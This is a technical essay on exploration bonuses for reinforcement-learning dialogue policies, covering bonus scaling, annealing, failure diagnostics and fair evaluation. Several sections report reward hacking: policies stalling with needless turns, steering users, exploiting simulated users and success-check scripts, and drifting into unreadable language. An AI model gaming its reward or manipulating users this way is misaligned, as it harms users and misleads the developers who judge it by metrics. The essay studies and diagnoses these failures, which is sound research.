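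Kamuni and colleagues label the two starting values ambiguously, so 5.0 is probably the one for dialogue acts, but this isn't certain.

Copying a coefficient from this table into another system would be a mistake, because the bonus also depends on the error that the coefficient multiplies. The errors for η = 1 in Cambridge and η = 0.01 on MultiWOZ come from different networks with different numbers of outputs, so either setting could produce the larger bonus. The useful figure is the bonus per turn after multiplication, but most of the studies don't report it.

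### Normalising and clipping

Normalising the bonus makes its size depend less on the network that computes it. For random network distillation, Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, which is the discounted sum of bonuses. This lets them use similar settings across games and stages of training. The bonus stays positive, however, so in a dialogue it would still offset part of the turn penalty.

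Wang and Chen also subtract the mean bonus, so an extra turn earns no bonus on average and the turn penalty keeps its full effect. Their large task rewards also discourage stalling. In the movie domain, stalling for all 40 turns would beat a success in 7 turns only if the bonus averaged more than 4.6 per turn. A bonus of that size is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and a policy that earned it on every turn would soon raise the mean, which would shrink the bonus.

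A bonus rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 never fades, which is a disadvantage late in training. The remaining errors are then small and mostly random, and dividing them by their small standard deviation enlarges them again. Familiar turns also earn less than the average and so receive a negative bonus, which gives the policy a slight reason to end a dialogue early.

Kamuni and colleagues clip the gradients of their bonus models at 10 so that a single odd conversation cannot change a model too much. Clipping the bonus itself adds a safeguard that a developer can check by hand. Under the PyDial scheme without discounting, if no turn can earn a bonus above 1, a failed dialogue totals at most 0, while a success within 19 turns totals at least 1 even with no bonus.

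This protects the success rate but doesn't keep dialogues short. A successful 12-turn dialogue with a bonus of 0.9 on every turn returns 18.8, more than the 13 from a successful 7-turn dialogue through familiar states. Keeping dialogues short requires a much lower cap.

### Annealing and preparing the bonus model

Reducing η to zero during training eventually resolves the conflict, because the policy ends up learning from the task reward alone. Forbes and colleagues describe an earlier method, PIES, that preserves the best policy in this way. They note as a drawback that the learner gets no help from the bonus for part of the training.

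In the MultiWOZ experiments, training lasted a million steps, and the coefficient reached 0.001 after 20,000 or 50,000. If both figures count the same kind of step, the policy spent at least 95 per cent of its training with almost no bonus. The gain in success would then have come from the bonus's effect early in training, perhaps by producing some successes sooner. The pseudocode in Kamuni and colleagues multiplies η by a constant factor at each step, whereas their list of settings gives a linear schedule.

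A fixed schedule requires the developer to guess when exploration will be finished, and to restart the schedule after adding a new domain. If the learner reuses old dialogues, a stored reward may include a bonus computed when η was high or the state was new. Wesselmann's store could hold 6,000 dialogues, more than the whole training run produced, so none were ever removed. With such a store, it is safer to save only the task reward and recompute the bonus at each update.

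Preparing the bonus model before training addresses the early period when an untrained model's errors make the bonus large but uninformative. Wesselmann trained the curiosity module on 340 batches of 64 recorded turns before the policy began to learn. Burda and colleagues took random actions for a short time before training to get initial estimates for scaling the inputs. Preparation also gives a first measurement of the bonus per turn, which developers need to choose η.

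The choice of recorded dialogues may matter because a module trained on competent dialogues predicts them well and so gives them smaller bonuses than incompetent ones. This is a reason to include dialogues from an early, weak policy, although the Cambridge policy did well anyway.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

Estimating the values of the task reward and the bonus separately, as in random network distillation, allows the bonus to have its own discount factor. A bonus of c on each of 25 turns has a present value of about 22c at γ = 0.99 and about 9c at γ = 0.9. The lower discount factor therefore makes stalling much less attractive without shrinking the bonus for the next turn.

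Burda and colleagues found that different discount factors for the game's rewards and the bonus were useful in Montezuma's Revenge. Raising the factor for the game's rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but also raising the factor for the bonus made performance worse. Using separate value estimates for the two rewards did not help by itself. Contrary to their expectations, a single estimate did slightly better than two when both rewards stopped at the end of the game.

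A stricter separation gives the bonus to only one part of the policy, as FeudalGain does with its asking policy. This works when one kind of action, such as asking questions, should earn the bonus. It is harder to apply to a novelty bonus, which is meant to influence all actions.

### Letting the task reward control the bonus

The remaining option is to adjust η automatically. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, begin by observing that bonuses help in some games and hurt in others. Random network distillation did far better than plain PPO in Montezuma's Revenge and far worse in James Bond. One fixed coefficient cannot suit both games, and the best value may also change during training.

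They therefore add a constraint: the policy trained with the bonus must earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without it. Nobody knows in advance how much that is, so the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the standard. The first policy, called the mixed policy, learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus,

where α is zero or more. When the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus loses influence. When it earns more, α falls. Relative to the task reward, the bonus has a weight of 1/(1 + α), so α = 9 reduces it to a tenth. The weight cannot exceed 1, which it reaches when α is zero, so the developer still has to scale the bonus sensibly beforehand.

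Collecting separate experience for two policies would require much more interaction with the environment. Chen and colleagues instead let one policy act while both learn, and swap their roles when progress stalls. They use PPO's clipped probability ratios to limit the error when one policy learns from the other's experience. They report consistent gains across 61 Atari games, and the method matched the better of the two alternatives in both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond.

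The approach suits dialogue in one respect, because a developer should be training a policy without the bonus anyway for comparison. But it needs reliable measurements. At a success rate of 90 per cent, 100 dialogues give a standard error of 3 percentage points, or 0.6 in reward under the PyDial scheme, and chance differences of that size would change α.

The turn penalty causes a more serious problem. Before either policy has completed a booking, the task-only policy may learn to hang up after one turn, for a return of −1, while an exploring policy that keeps trying until the turn limit gets −25. The constraint would count this difference as a loss of task reward and reduce the bonus just when the system needs to explore. Comparing the policies by success rate would avoid this, because both would score zero until one completed a booking.

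## Recognising a policy that serves the bonus instead of the user

A policy that serves users poorly can seem to be training well if the developer plots only the combined reward. In Wesselmann's run with η = 10, that reward kept rising while successful dialogues became rarer. Other failures leave the success rate unchanged or even raise it, and some occur without any bonus. These failures show up in the logs in different ways.

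### Surprises that never run out

In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a nine-room maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. The agent never found that room without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

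In the noisy-television problem, practice doesn't make the next picture on the screen easier to predict, so the bonus for surprise never fades. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak prediction model or hidden information causes the same problem, even if nothing in the environment is truly random. Dialogue always involves hidden information. A simulated user may pursue its goal quite predictably, but its answers look random to the system because the system cannot see the goal.

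*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured how much exploring by prediction error harmed learning in a grid of 900 squares. Of these, 450 each had a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the rest showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps of exploring by prediction error, the agent's model still had an average error of 7.1 on the fixed patterns, about the same as the unavoidable error on the random ones. An agent that moved at random ended with an error of 2.3.

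In dialogue, recognition errors and users' changes of mind remain unpredictable however long training lasts. Wesselmann expected that, once the curiosity module had learned, only actions that provoke unpredictable replies would still earn a bonus.

A curiosity bonus rewards a system for encountering anything unpredictable, including relevant details such as the user's choice of food. A policy can therefore pursue the bonus instead of serving the user, even though belief states contain little irrelevant noise and curiosity worked tolerably well in Wesselmann's experiments without an encoder.

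A better reason for optimism is that, as Wesselmann's test of repeated questions suggested, each slot usually surprises the system only once per dialogue. The exception is a recognition error. Suppose the system is 95 per cent sure that the user wants the centre, and it asks again. The recogniser gives a weight of 0.8 to whatever it hears, and it mishears "centre" as "north" 15 per cent of the time. The belief in "centre" then becomes either 0.99 or 0.19, with "north" at 0.80 in the second case. Even a perfectly trained forward model has an expected loss of

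½ × 0.15 × 0.85 × (0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.08.

At η = 1, repeating the question about the area adds a bonus of 0.08 and a turn penalty of 1, so it lowers the total reward. At η = 100, the bonus is 8, which exceeds the penalty, so the policy could keep asking until the user gives up.

The noisy-television problem is therefore established in mazes and plausible in dialogue. Wesselmann's results for η = 10 show that success fell, but not which replies earned the bonus.

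A developer can look for this problem by plotting the average bonus for each action over time. The bonus for a learnable action should fall towards zero, while one that comes from noise levels off above zero. The developer can also run the same policy with recognition errors switched off, in which case a bonus that depends on mishearing should drop sharply.

The available remedies all have gaps:

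- **Filtering the state.** The curiosity module's encoder should discard noise that the agent does not influence. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, this fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then depends on its actions. A question to a user works like a remote control, since the system decides when to ask but cannot predict the answer.
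- **Rewarding novelty.** Random network distillation does not have to predict what comes next, but a stream of unfamiliar pictures still earns a bonus. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried the television through a maze, and distillation gave its largest bonuses for watching it. The television did not distract plain PPO, which had no bonus. The only method that beat plain PPO also judged how novel each surprise was, and it won by just 0.90 to 0.85.
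- **Rewarding improvement.** A reward for better predictions should ignore noise, but in the grid of *Curiosity-Critic*, an early method of this kind ended with an error of 2.9, worse than wandering at random.
- **Using the error as a potential.** Lidayan and colleagues note that the agent would then gain reward when it started watching television and lose it again on looking away. This removes the incentive to keep watching, but the error must act as a potential throughout training, including at the end of each dialogue.

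For a small booking policy, a low coefficient is the simplest protection.

### Needless turns

A bonus can greatly lengthen an episode, as experiments with games have shown. Burda and colleagues had two curious agents control the paddles in Pong, with no reward for scoring. The agents' rallies grew longer until the game emulator broke down, changed colours at random and stopped responding. In other games, curious agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the start, which they already knew well.

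A dialogue policy can prolong a conversation by repeating questions, asking about things that don't matter, or holding back an answer it already has. The example below uses PyDial's reward scheme, which gives 20 for success and −1 per turn. A single policy also receives a bonus of three times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the beliefs before and after each turn. The user wants a cheap restaurant in the centre and its phone number, and doesn't mind what food it serves. Only one restaurant qualifies.

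| Turn | System act | Result | Task reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request(pricerange) | The system is 95% sure of "cheap" | −1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | request(area) | The system learns "centre" | −1 | 3.00 |
| 3 | request(food) | The user has no preference | −1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | request(pricerange) | The recogniser hears "expensive" | −1 | 1.83 |
| 5 | request(pricerange) | The recogniser hears "cheap" | −1 | 0.99 |
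| 6 | inform(name) | The user asks for the phone number | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | inform(phone) | The user has everything | +19 | 0 |
| Total | | | 13 | 11.82 |

The system could have named the restaurant on turn 3. Without the three extra questions, the task reward would have been 16 and the bonus 6, for a total of 22. The longer dialogue totals 24.82, so training favours it. The food question cannot change the recommendation, and the repeated price questions only create a misunderstanding and then mostly repair it.

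Both versions count as successes, so the success rate would not reveal the problem. The average number of turns would, and so would the share of questions about slots the system had already asked about. It is also useful to count the turns between when the system first has enough information to answer and when it answers. In this dialogue, the delay is three turns.

Language-model dialogues have already shown this failure. Conversations were longer when Wan and colleagues rewarded the teacher for its current knowledge of the student instead of the increase in that knowledge, and when Kong and colleagues stopped adjusting the weight of their information reward. But in the MultiWOZ experiments, novelty bonuses shortened the average dialogue.

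Besides shrinking the bonus, a developer can give it only for the first question about each slot, which would remove the incentive for turns 4 and 5. The food question would still earn 3, but a sensible second question after a mishearing would earn nothing. An action mask that blocks repeated questions is riskier because it can stop the system from correcting a real mistake.

### Credit for what the user volunteered

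An information bonus rewards whatever the system did just before its belief changed. FeudalGain therefore gives this bonus only for questions. A simpler design that gave it for every action could teach a policy to make wrong suggestions early, because users' corrections would change the system's belief, though this is an inference.

Talkative simulated users cause a related failure, which Deng and colleagues observed: even vague questions earn rewards.

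The task reward gives little warning of this. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which evaluates language models in the role of the user, found that their most common fault was revealing information too early. The agents' pass rate was only 4 percentage points lower in conversations with this fault than in those without it, compared with a difference of 52 points when the simulated user departed from its goal. A developer who tracks only task success is therefore much more likely to notice a simulated user that pursues the wrong goal than one that reveals information too early.

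Logs should record which slot each question was about and which slots changed afterwards. If half the bonus comes from slots the system did not ask about, users are volunteering much of the information it is rewarded for collecting. Giving the bonus only for changes in the requested slot fixes this in a pipeline system, but a useful open question, such as "What are you looking for?", then gets no bonus.

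### Steering the user

A policy can also raise its bonus by changing what the user says. If the bonus rewards certainty, it rises when answers are easy to classify, so the system may suggest an answer and wait for the user to agree. A bonus for prediction error rises with erratic replies, which a confusing question may provoke.

In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the teacher served the bonus instead of the user by talking simulated students into liking hands-on activities. Rewarding accurate beliefs reduces the incentive to do this, but doesn't ensure that the conversation is useful. In one sample under such a reward, the student asks for stories and the teacher proposes one story idea after another. The student says they are learning a lot, although the teacher has not told them any facts about animals.

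In booking, steering is still an inference, because PyDial's simulated users keep to their goals.

A developer can detect steering in simulation by comparing the preferences recorded at the end with the goals drawn at the start. If 30 per cent of users start out wanting the centre and 45 per cent are recorded as wanting it at the end, the system is either misunderstanding them or persuading them. Fixing the goal before the conversation and scoring beliefs against it removes the reward for persuasion. With real customers, nobody knows the true goal, so the closest substitute is to assign some of them to a policy trained without the bonus and compare what the two groups choose.

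### Exploiting the simulated user

Simulated users can have weaknesses that real ones lack. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both scored 0 if they failed to agree. The models first learned to imitate people, then practised by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitation model.

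| Model | Score, simulated partner | Score, people | Agreement, simulated partner | Agreement, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and planning ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score against the simulated partner by 1.7 points but lowered it against people by 0.4. The trained models tended to rephrase the same demand on every turn. The simulated partner often gave in, whereas people often walked away, even though that earned them nothing. When people did agree to a deal, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than the one trained by imitation (6.4 against 6.2), so its lower overall score against people came mainly from failing to reach deals.

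Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, found a more extreme case in the same game. One model's average score rose from 3.75 to 7.61 while the number of different replies it used fell from 109 to 5. It had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. Counting distinct replies is easy and makes a collapse like this hard to miss.

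In a more recent example, *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained tool-using agents with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. It compared two temperatures for the simulator, a setting that controls how much its wording varies. At 0.1, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than at 1.0, but its results on τ²-Bench deteriorated. *LOGIGEN* calls this user-simulator hacking. An agent can learn phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from a predictable customer.

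The negotiation models and *LOGIGEN* show agents exploiting simulated users, and other studies show how much opportunity there is to do so. *ARGUS* (2026) checked whether simulated users followed their instructions. With the baseline simulators, 48 to 61 per cent of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the user had broken those instructions, such as by revealing key information early or giving in when the agent struggled. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns about simulators that agree with an agent's mistakes, because the agent can learn to seek approval instead of completing the task.

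None of these agents needed an intrinsic reward to find a loophole. An exploration bonus might make finding one more likely, because it leads the policy to try more things, but this is an inference.

The clearest sign in the logs is a growing gap between the policy's success with the training simulator and its success with another simulator. A single score is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the simulated user. In *UserProxyBench*, the same GPT-5.5 agent had an average reward of 0.644 with one simulated user and 0.796 with another.

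### Better simulated users

*LOGIGEN* addressed this by keeping the more varied simulated customer, run at temperature 1.0. This prevents the agent from relying on fixed phrases, but the customer is still the same model, with the same tendency to help.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how such models differ from real users. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded with 63.6 per cent of people and with up to 77.8 per cent of simulated users. Very short messages made up 29 per cent of people's turns and 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people.

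Asking a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

Training a model specifically to simulate users looks more promising. Phan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine other models playing the user. This shows that the agents had not merely adapted to one simulator, but since all nine test users were also simulated, it doesn't show that the agents would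 do better with people.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that a simulator can exploit a flawed measure of naturalness during training and become easier to tell apart from real users. Continually retraining the discriminator, the model that tries to distinguish simulated users from real ones, prevented this.

Making users less forthcoming during training is not enough either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tried several schedules for introducing users who withhold information, but none produced an agent that served such users better than one trained with forthcoming users. If the user never reveals a detail the task requires, the agent may fail however well it asks, so it learns little from the reward.

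### Exploiting the success check

A policy can also pass the automated success check without satisfying the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that τ-bench requires the final database to match the correct one exactly and the agent's messages to contain certain text, such as a price the customer asked for. The database requirement is hard to meet by accident, but an agent that recited every price it could find would meet the text requirement.

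People often disagree with this check. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged 33 per cent of the conversations that passed to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6 per cent of those that failed to be successes. Some disagreement is legitimate, since a customer may not know about a company rule that the agent broke. Still, an agent can pass more often without satisfying more customers.

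Zhao and colleagues found that their model exploited the evaluation script on MultiWOZ. The script checked replies for train numbers, places and days, so the model learned to output a stream of them, and its success rate rose from 61 to 79 per cent. Developers can catch this by reading a sample of the dialogues scored as successful, which people tend to skip because nothing seems to have gone wrong. Penalising irrelevant details would help, but a penalty based on length alone would also discourage useful explanations.

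### Losing normal language

The MultiWOZ model could fill its replies with train numbers because it treated every word as an action. Reinforcement learning then changes any word when doing so raises the reward, including the words that make a sentence readable. A policy that chooses from a list of dialogue acts doesn't have this problem, because a template or a separate model writes the sentence.

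Perplexity and BLEU both show the damage. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. BLEU measures how closely a reply matches one written by a person, from 0 to 100.

| Model on MultiWOZ | Success, % | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words as actions, before reinforcement learning | 61.0 | 3.98 | 18.9 |
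| Words as actions, after | 79.1 | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Latent actions, before | 57.4 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Latent actions, after | 79.2 | 5.22 | 12.8 |

One reply from the word-level model contains the placeholder for a train number four times and the one for a day twice, then breaks off at "leaving". The model was answering turns from recorded dialogues, so the user carried on as if each reply made sense. A real user would have asked what the system meant.

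Zhao and colleagues propose the latent actions in the table as a remedy. An encoder reads the conversation and chooses a code of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values. A decoder trained on human dialogues turns the code into a sentence. Reinforcement learning changes only the encoder, so the system can learn what to say without losing the decoder's fluency. Success rose as much as with word-level training, and perplexity barely changed. BLEU still fell by a third, though some of that drop may reflect different choices about what to tell the user. A version with continuous codes was unstable, perhaps because training led the encoder to produce codes that the decoder had never seen.

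An older remedy is to keep imitating people during reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues made one imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates. They also kept the simulated partner fixed, because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. Perplexity then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Zhao and colleagues tried one imitation update per hundred on MultiWOZ, which restored readable sentences but limited the gain in success.

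These systems learned from task rewards alone, so removing an intrinsic reward doesn't remove the problem. A bonus for unusual wording can make it worse, as the maths experiments with novelty bonuses showed.

Later researchers have kept some of these precautions. Feng and colleagues note that a reply can draw on a vocabulary of more than 30,000 words, which makes the training signal noisy and can cause training to diverge. They use a less noisy estimate of how each change affects the reward and add a term that keeps replies close to those in the recorded dialogues.

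Many language-model systems use a KL penalty for this purpose, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting version. *LOGIGEN* set the penalty to zero, and its 8-billion-parameter agent still improved from 53.5 to 71.8 per cent on τ²-Bench. Its reward depended on the database, and the simulated customer had to understand the agent well enough to continue, so gibberish would probably have failed. But the benchmark measures completed tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the agent remained pleasant to talk to.

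Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring training by saving the perplexity and task reward of each version of the model. The developer can then plot the best reward achieved at each level of perplexity. If the reward improves only when perplexity rises sharply, the model is gaining reward by producing worse language.

### What to plot

Developers should plot the task reward and the bonus as separate curves, alongside task success, number of turns, repeated acts and user ratings. A repeated act is a request or confirmation for a slot that the system has already asked about. The ratings should come from people, even if there are only a few dozen per checkpoint, because a language model's ratings can be inaccurate. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale.

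The table gives the patterns to expect. Those for failures that researchers have not observed in dialogue are predictions.

| Task reward | Bonus | Success | Turns | Repeated acts | User ratings | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down, or steady for information gain | Up | Down | Down | Up | Healthy learning |
| Down | Up | Down or near zero | Often up | Often up | Down | The bonus outweighs the task (observed in dialogue) |
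| Flat or down | High for a few actions and not fading | Flat or down | Flat or up | Up | Down | Endless surprises (inferred from mazes) |
| Slightly down | Up | Flat | Up | Up | Down | Needless turns (observed with language models) |
| Flat | High for slots the system did not ask about | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Credit for volunteered information (observed with language models) |
| Flat or up | Up | Flat or up | Flat | Flat | Up or down | Steering (observed in simulated tutoring, inferred for booking) |
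| Up | Any | Up, but not with other simulators or human judges | Any | Often up | Down | An exploited simulator or success check (observed in dialogue) |
| Up | Any | Up | Any | Any | Down | Loss of normal language, if perplexity also rises (observed in dialogue) |

All the curves should come from the same set of user goals at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a batch of difficult goals can lengthen dialogues and lower success, which looks much like a policy optimising the bonus instead of serving the user.

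## Testing whether the bonus helped

Training curves can show that a bonus is harmful, but good curves don't prove that it helped, because the policy might have learned just as well without it. To find out, a developer has to train the same system with and without the bonus. Many published comparisons unfairly favor the bonus.

### Equal tuning and equal budgets

The first step is to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. Kamuni and colleagues adjusted PPO's settings, froze them, and then ran a grid search over the settings of the distillation bonus. A fairer design would have given PPO a second search of the same size.

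Extra trials raise a method's best score even when no version is better than the others. For example, if 20 versions of a bonus are equally good and the success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, then after one run of each, the best will typically score about 7.5 points above their true average. The developer can correct for this by training the winning version again with new random seeds and reporting only those runs.

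Both methods should also get the same number of dialogues, including any used to train the bonus model. Wesselmann applied this rule by giving the curiosity policies 1,000 fewer dialogues than the baseline. Demonstrations and recorded conversations also count if only one method uses them.

### Scoring the policy without its bonus

The test should use the task reward and the success rate, with the bonus left out. It helps to report both because they can rank systems differently. For San Francisco restaurants, with masks and 15 per cent errors, *What does the user want?* reports a success rate of 95.1 per cent for FeudalGain and 91.9 per cent for single-domain STRAC, but FeudalGain's task reward was slightly lower, at 10.4 compared with 10.5.

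Under the PyDial scheme, the average number of turns is 20 times the success rate, minus the average reward, so FeudalGain's dialogues were about 0.7 turns longer. Whether 3 more successes per 100 dialogues are worth the extra length depends on the users, but the success rate alone would not have shown that the dialogues were longer.

### Sampling error and lucky training runs

In the MultiWOZ experiment, the policy with distillation on sentences succeeded in 73 per cent of dialogues and plain PPO in 60 per cent. With 1,000 test dialogues each, the standard error of the difference is

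√(0.73 × 0.27 / 1000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points.

The 13-point gap is about six standard errors.

But this calculation treats the two trained policies as fixed, so it shows only that one particular policy beats another. Training also involves chance, because the seed determines the network's initial weights, the order of the user goals and the random actions. A second run with a different seed but otherwise identical settings might produce a policy that succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time, and testing the first policy on a million dialogues would not reveal this.

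Success rates can vary widely between training seeds. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained five policies that differed only in their seeds and tested each on 1,000 dialogues with an unfamiliar simulated user. The average success rate was 45.5 per cent and the best was 71.5, so the other four policies averaged 39. Sampling error for a single policy is at most 1.6 points, so nearly all of the gap between the best policy and the others came from training.

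To estimate this variation, the developer trains each method several times and calculates the standard deviation, s, of the success rates. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

√(s₁²/n + s₂²/n).

This covers both sources of chance, because each measured success rate includes its own sampling error. If s is 5 points for both methods, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points with one run each, 3.2 with five and 2.2 with ten. A 13-point gain from single runs would be 1.8 standard errors. With few runs, the estimate of s is uncertain, so a t-test is safer than treating two standard errors as proof.

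More test dialogues are a poor substitute for more training runs. Suppose the true success rates of trained policies have a mean of 70 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing one policy on 1,000 dialogues estimates the method's average with a standard error of 5.2 points. Testing ten policies on 100 dialogues each reduces the standard error to 2.1 points, but training ten policies takes longer.

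Game researchers often report bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the runs many times and averaging each resample. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with ten seeds. *CALE* (2024), a benchmark of Atari games, uses five runs and stratified resampling, which keeps each game's share of the results constant and would suit PyDial's 18 tasks. *CALE* also averages only the middle half of the scores, which is riskier for dialogue because it can drop collapsed runs that a developer needs to know about.

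### Changing one thing at a time

A new method usually changes more than the reward. In Chien and Hsu's *Stochastic Curiosity Exploration for Dialogue Systems*, the baseline takes random actions and the full method does not, so the average gain of 5.5 points reflects both the bonus and the removal of random actions. They also trained a version that kept the random actions and added the stochastic bonus without mutual information. It gained 2.9 points, which is the best estimate of that bonus's own effect. The rest of the gain came from dropping the random actions and adding mutual information.

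None of these dialogue studies tried a constant bonus equal to the average of the real one, which would be a useful control. A constant bonus offsets the turn penalty by the same amount on average but doesn't favour unfamiliar dialogues. If it works as well as the real bonus, the gain came from a lower penalty on long conversations.

### What happened when researchers retested bonuses in games

Most of the evidence for exploration bonuses came from a few very hard Atari games, and each new method was tested with a different learner and amount of training. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues removed those differences in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). They attached each bonus to the same learner, an improved DQN called Rainbow, trained it for 200 million frames, and averaged five runs on each of 60 games.

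The table gives some of the final scores. "Pseudo-counts" is the simpler of the two versions they tested, and noisy networks explore without a bonus.

| Game | ε-greedy | Random network distillation | Curiosity module | Pseudo-counts | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge (hard) | 780 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar (hard) | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
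| Venture (hard) | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| Private Eye (hard) | 26,039 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| Asterix (easy) | 17,337 | 18,773 | 17,287 | 14,856 | 42,993 |
| Space Invaders (easy) | 4,172 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 2,229 | 9,719 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, distillation multiplied the score by more than six. The gain did not carry over even to the other hard games, and in Gravitar every bonus did worse than random actions. Across all 60 games, distillation scored higher than ε-greedy exploration in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one. Noisy networks scored higher in 44.

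The tuning favoured the bonuses, which makes the result more convincing. Taïga and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of settings for distillation and the curiosity module, but left Rainbow's own settings unchanged. They had tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary, so they tuned two of the bonuses again on five easier games and reached the same conclusion. Training for a billion frames didn't help the bonuses on the hard games either, except in Montezuma's Revenge, where distillation kept improving.

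They suggest this is because Rainbow already provides part of the bonus's benefit. It replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a reward for seeking it out again.

This result may not apply to all bonuses. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), the same researchers acknowledge that they tested distillation without companion techniques that had been critical to its original performance. Later bonuses have done better. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) kept the learner's architecture fixed, averaged results over six seeds, and reached superhuman scores on all eight of its hard games.

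Results still differ between hard and ordinary games. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that explores without a novelty bonus. The method improved PPO on most of 57 games but did poorly in Montezuma's Revenge. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately includes both hard and easy games in its tests.

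Developers should test a dialogue bonus on ordinary tasks as well as the one that inspired it, since a bonus added to improve results on the laptop task may worsen them on the Cambridge restaurant task. They should also include noisy networks among the baselines, because these are easy to add and often beat the bonuses. A gain over a weak learner may disappear with a stronger one, as Wang and Chen found in restaurant booking.

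Bonuses may still be useful in dialogue despite these results. The experiment did not include rewards for learning about a user, which have no real equivalent in these games. The game agents also had far more experience to learn from. At one action every four frames, 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions, while 4,000 dialogues of eight turns contain 32,000. Dialogue researchers often care most about fast early learning, which final game scores don't measure. But the early scores are not encouraging either. After 10 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, distillation averaged 1.5 points and ε-greedy exploration averaged 0.5.

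### Training with one simulated user and testing with another

A bonus can also help a policy learn patterns specific to one simulated user. Researchers can test for this by training the policy with one simulated user and evaluating it with another.

Kreyssig and colleagues compared PyDial's agenda-based simulated user, which follows hand-written rules, with a neural one trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues about restaurants. The neural user writes sentences and can change its goal when no restaurant fits. They used GP-SARSA to train five policies with each user for 4,000 dialogues, then tested every policy with both users. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

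| Trained with | Tested with the agenda-based user | Tested with the neural user |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based user | 99.5 | 45.5 |
| Neural user | 94.0 | 96.6 |

The policies in the first row had nearly perfect scores with the agenda-based user but failed more than half the time with a user who behaved differently. A developer who tested only with the agenda-based user would have preferred them.

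The neural user also had weaknesses. Policies trained with it for only 1,000 dialogues succeeded in 97.3 per cent of dialogues with the agenda-based user. Further training lowered this to 94.0 per cent but raised success with the neural user. This happened with all five seeds, which suggests that the policies were learning to exploit the neural user's quirks.

Kreyssig and colleagues then tested four policies with people, collecting 250 dialogues for each. The two trained with the neural user succeeded in 91.8 and 93.4 per cent of dialogues, and the two trained with the agenda-based user in 90.0 and 88.5 per cent. The policies trained with the neural user did better again, but by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 51 in simulation. The 3-point gap is 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The difference in robustness measured with the second simulator may be real, but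 the simulation greatly exaggerated how much it mattered.

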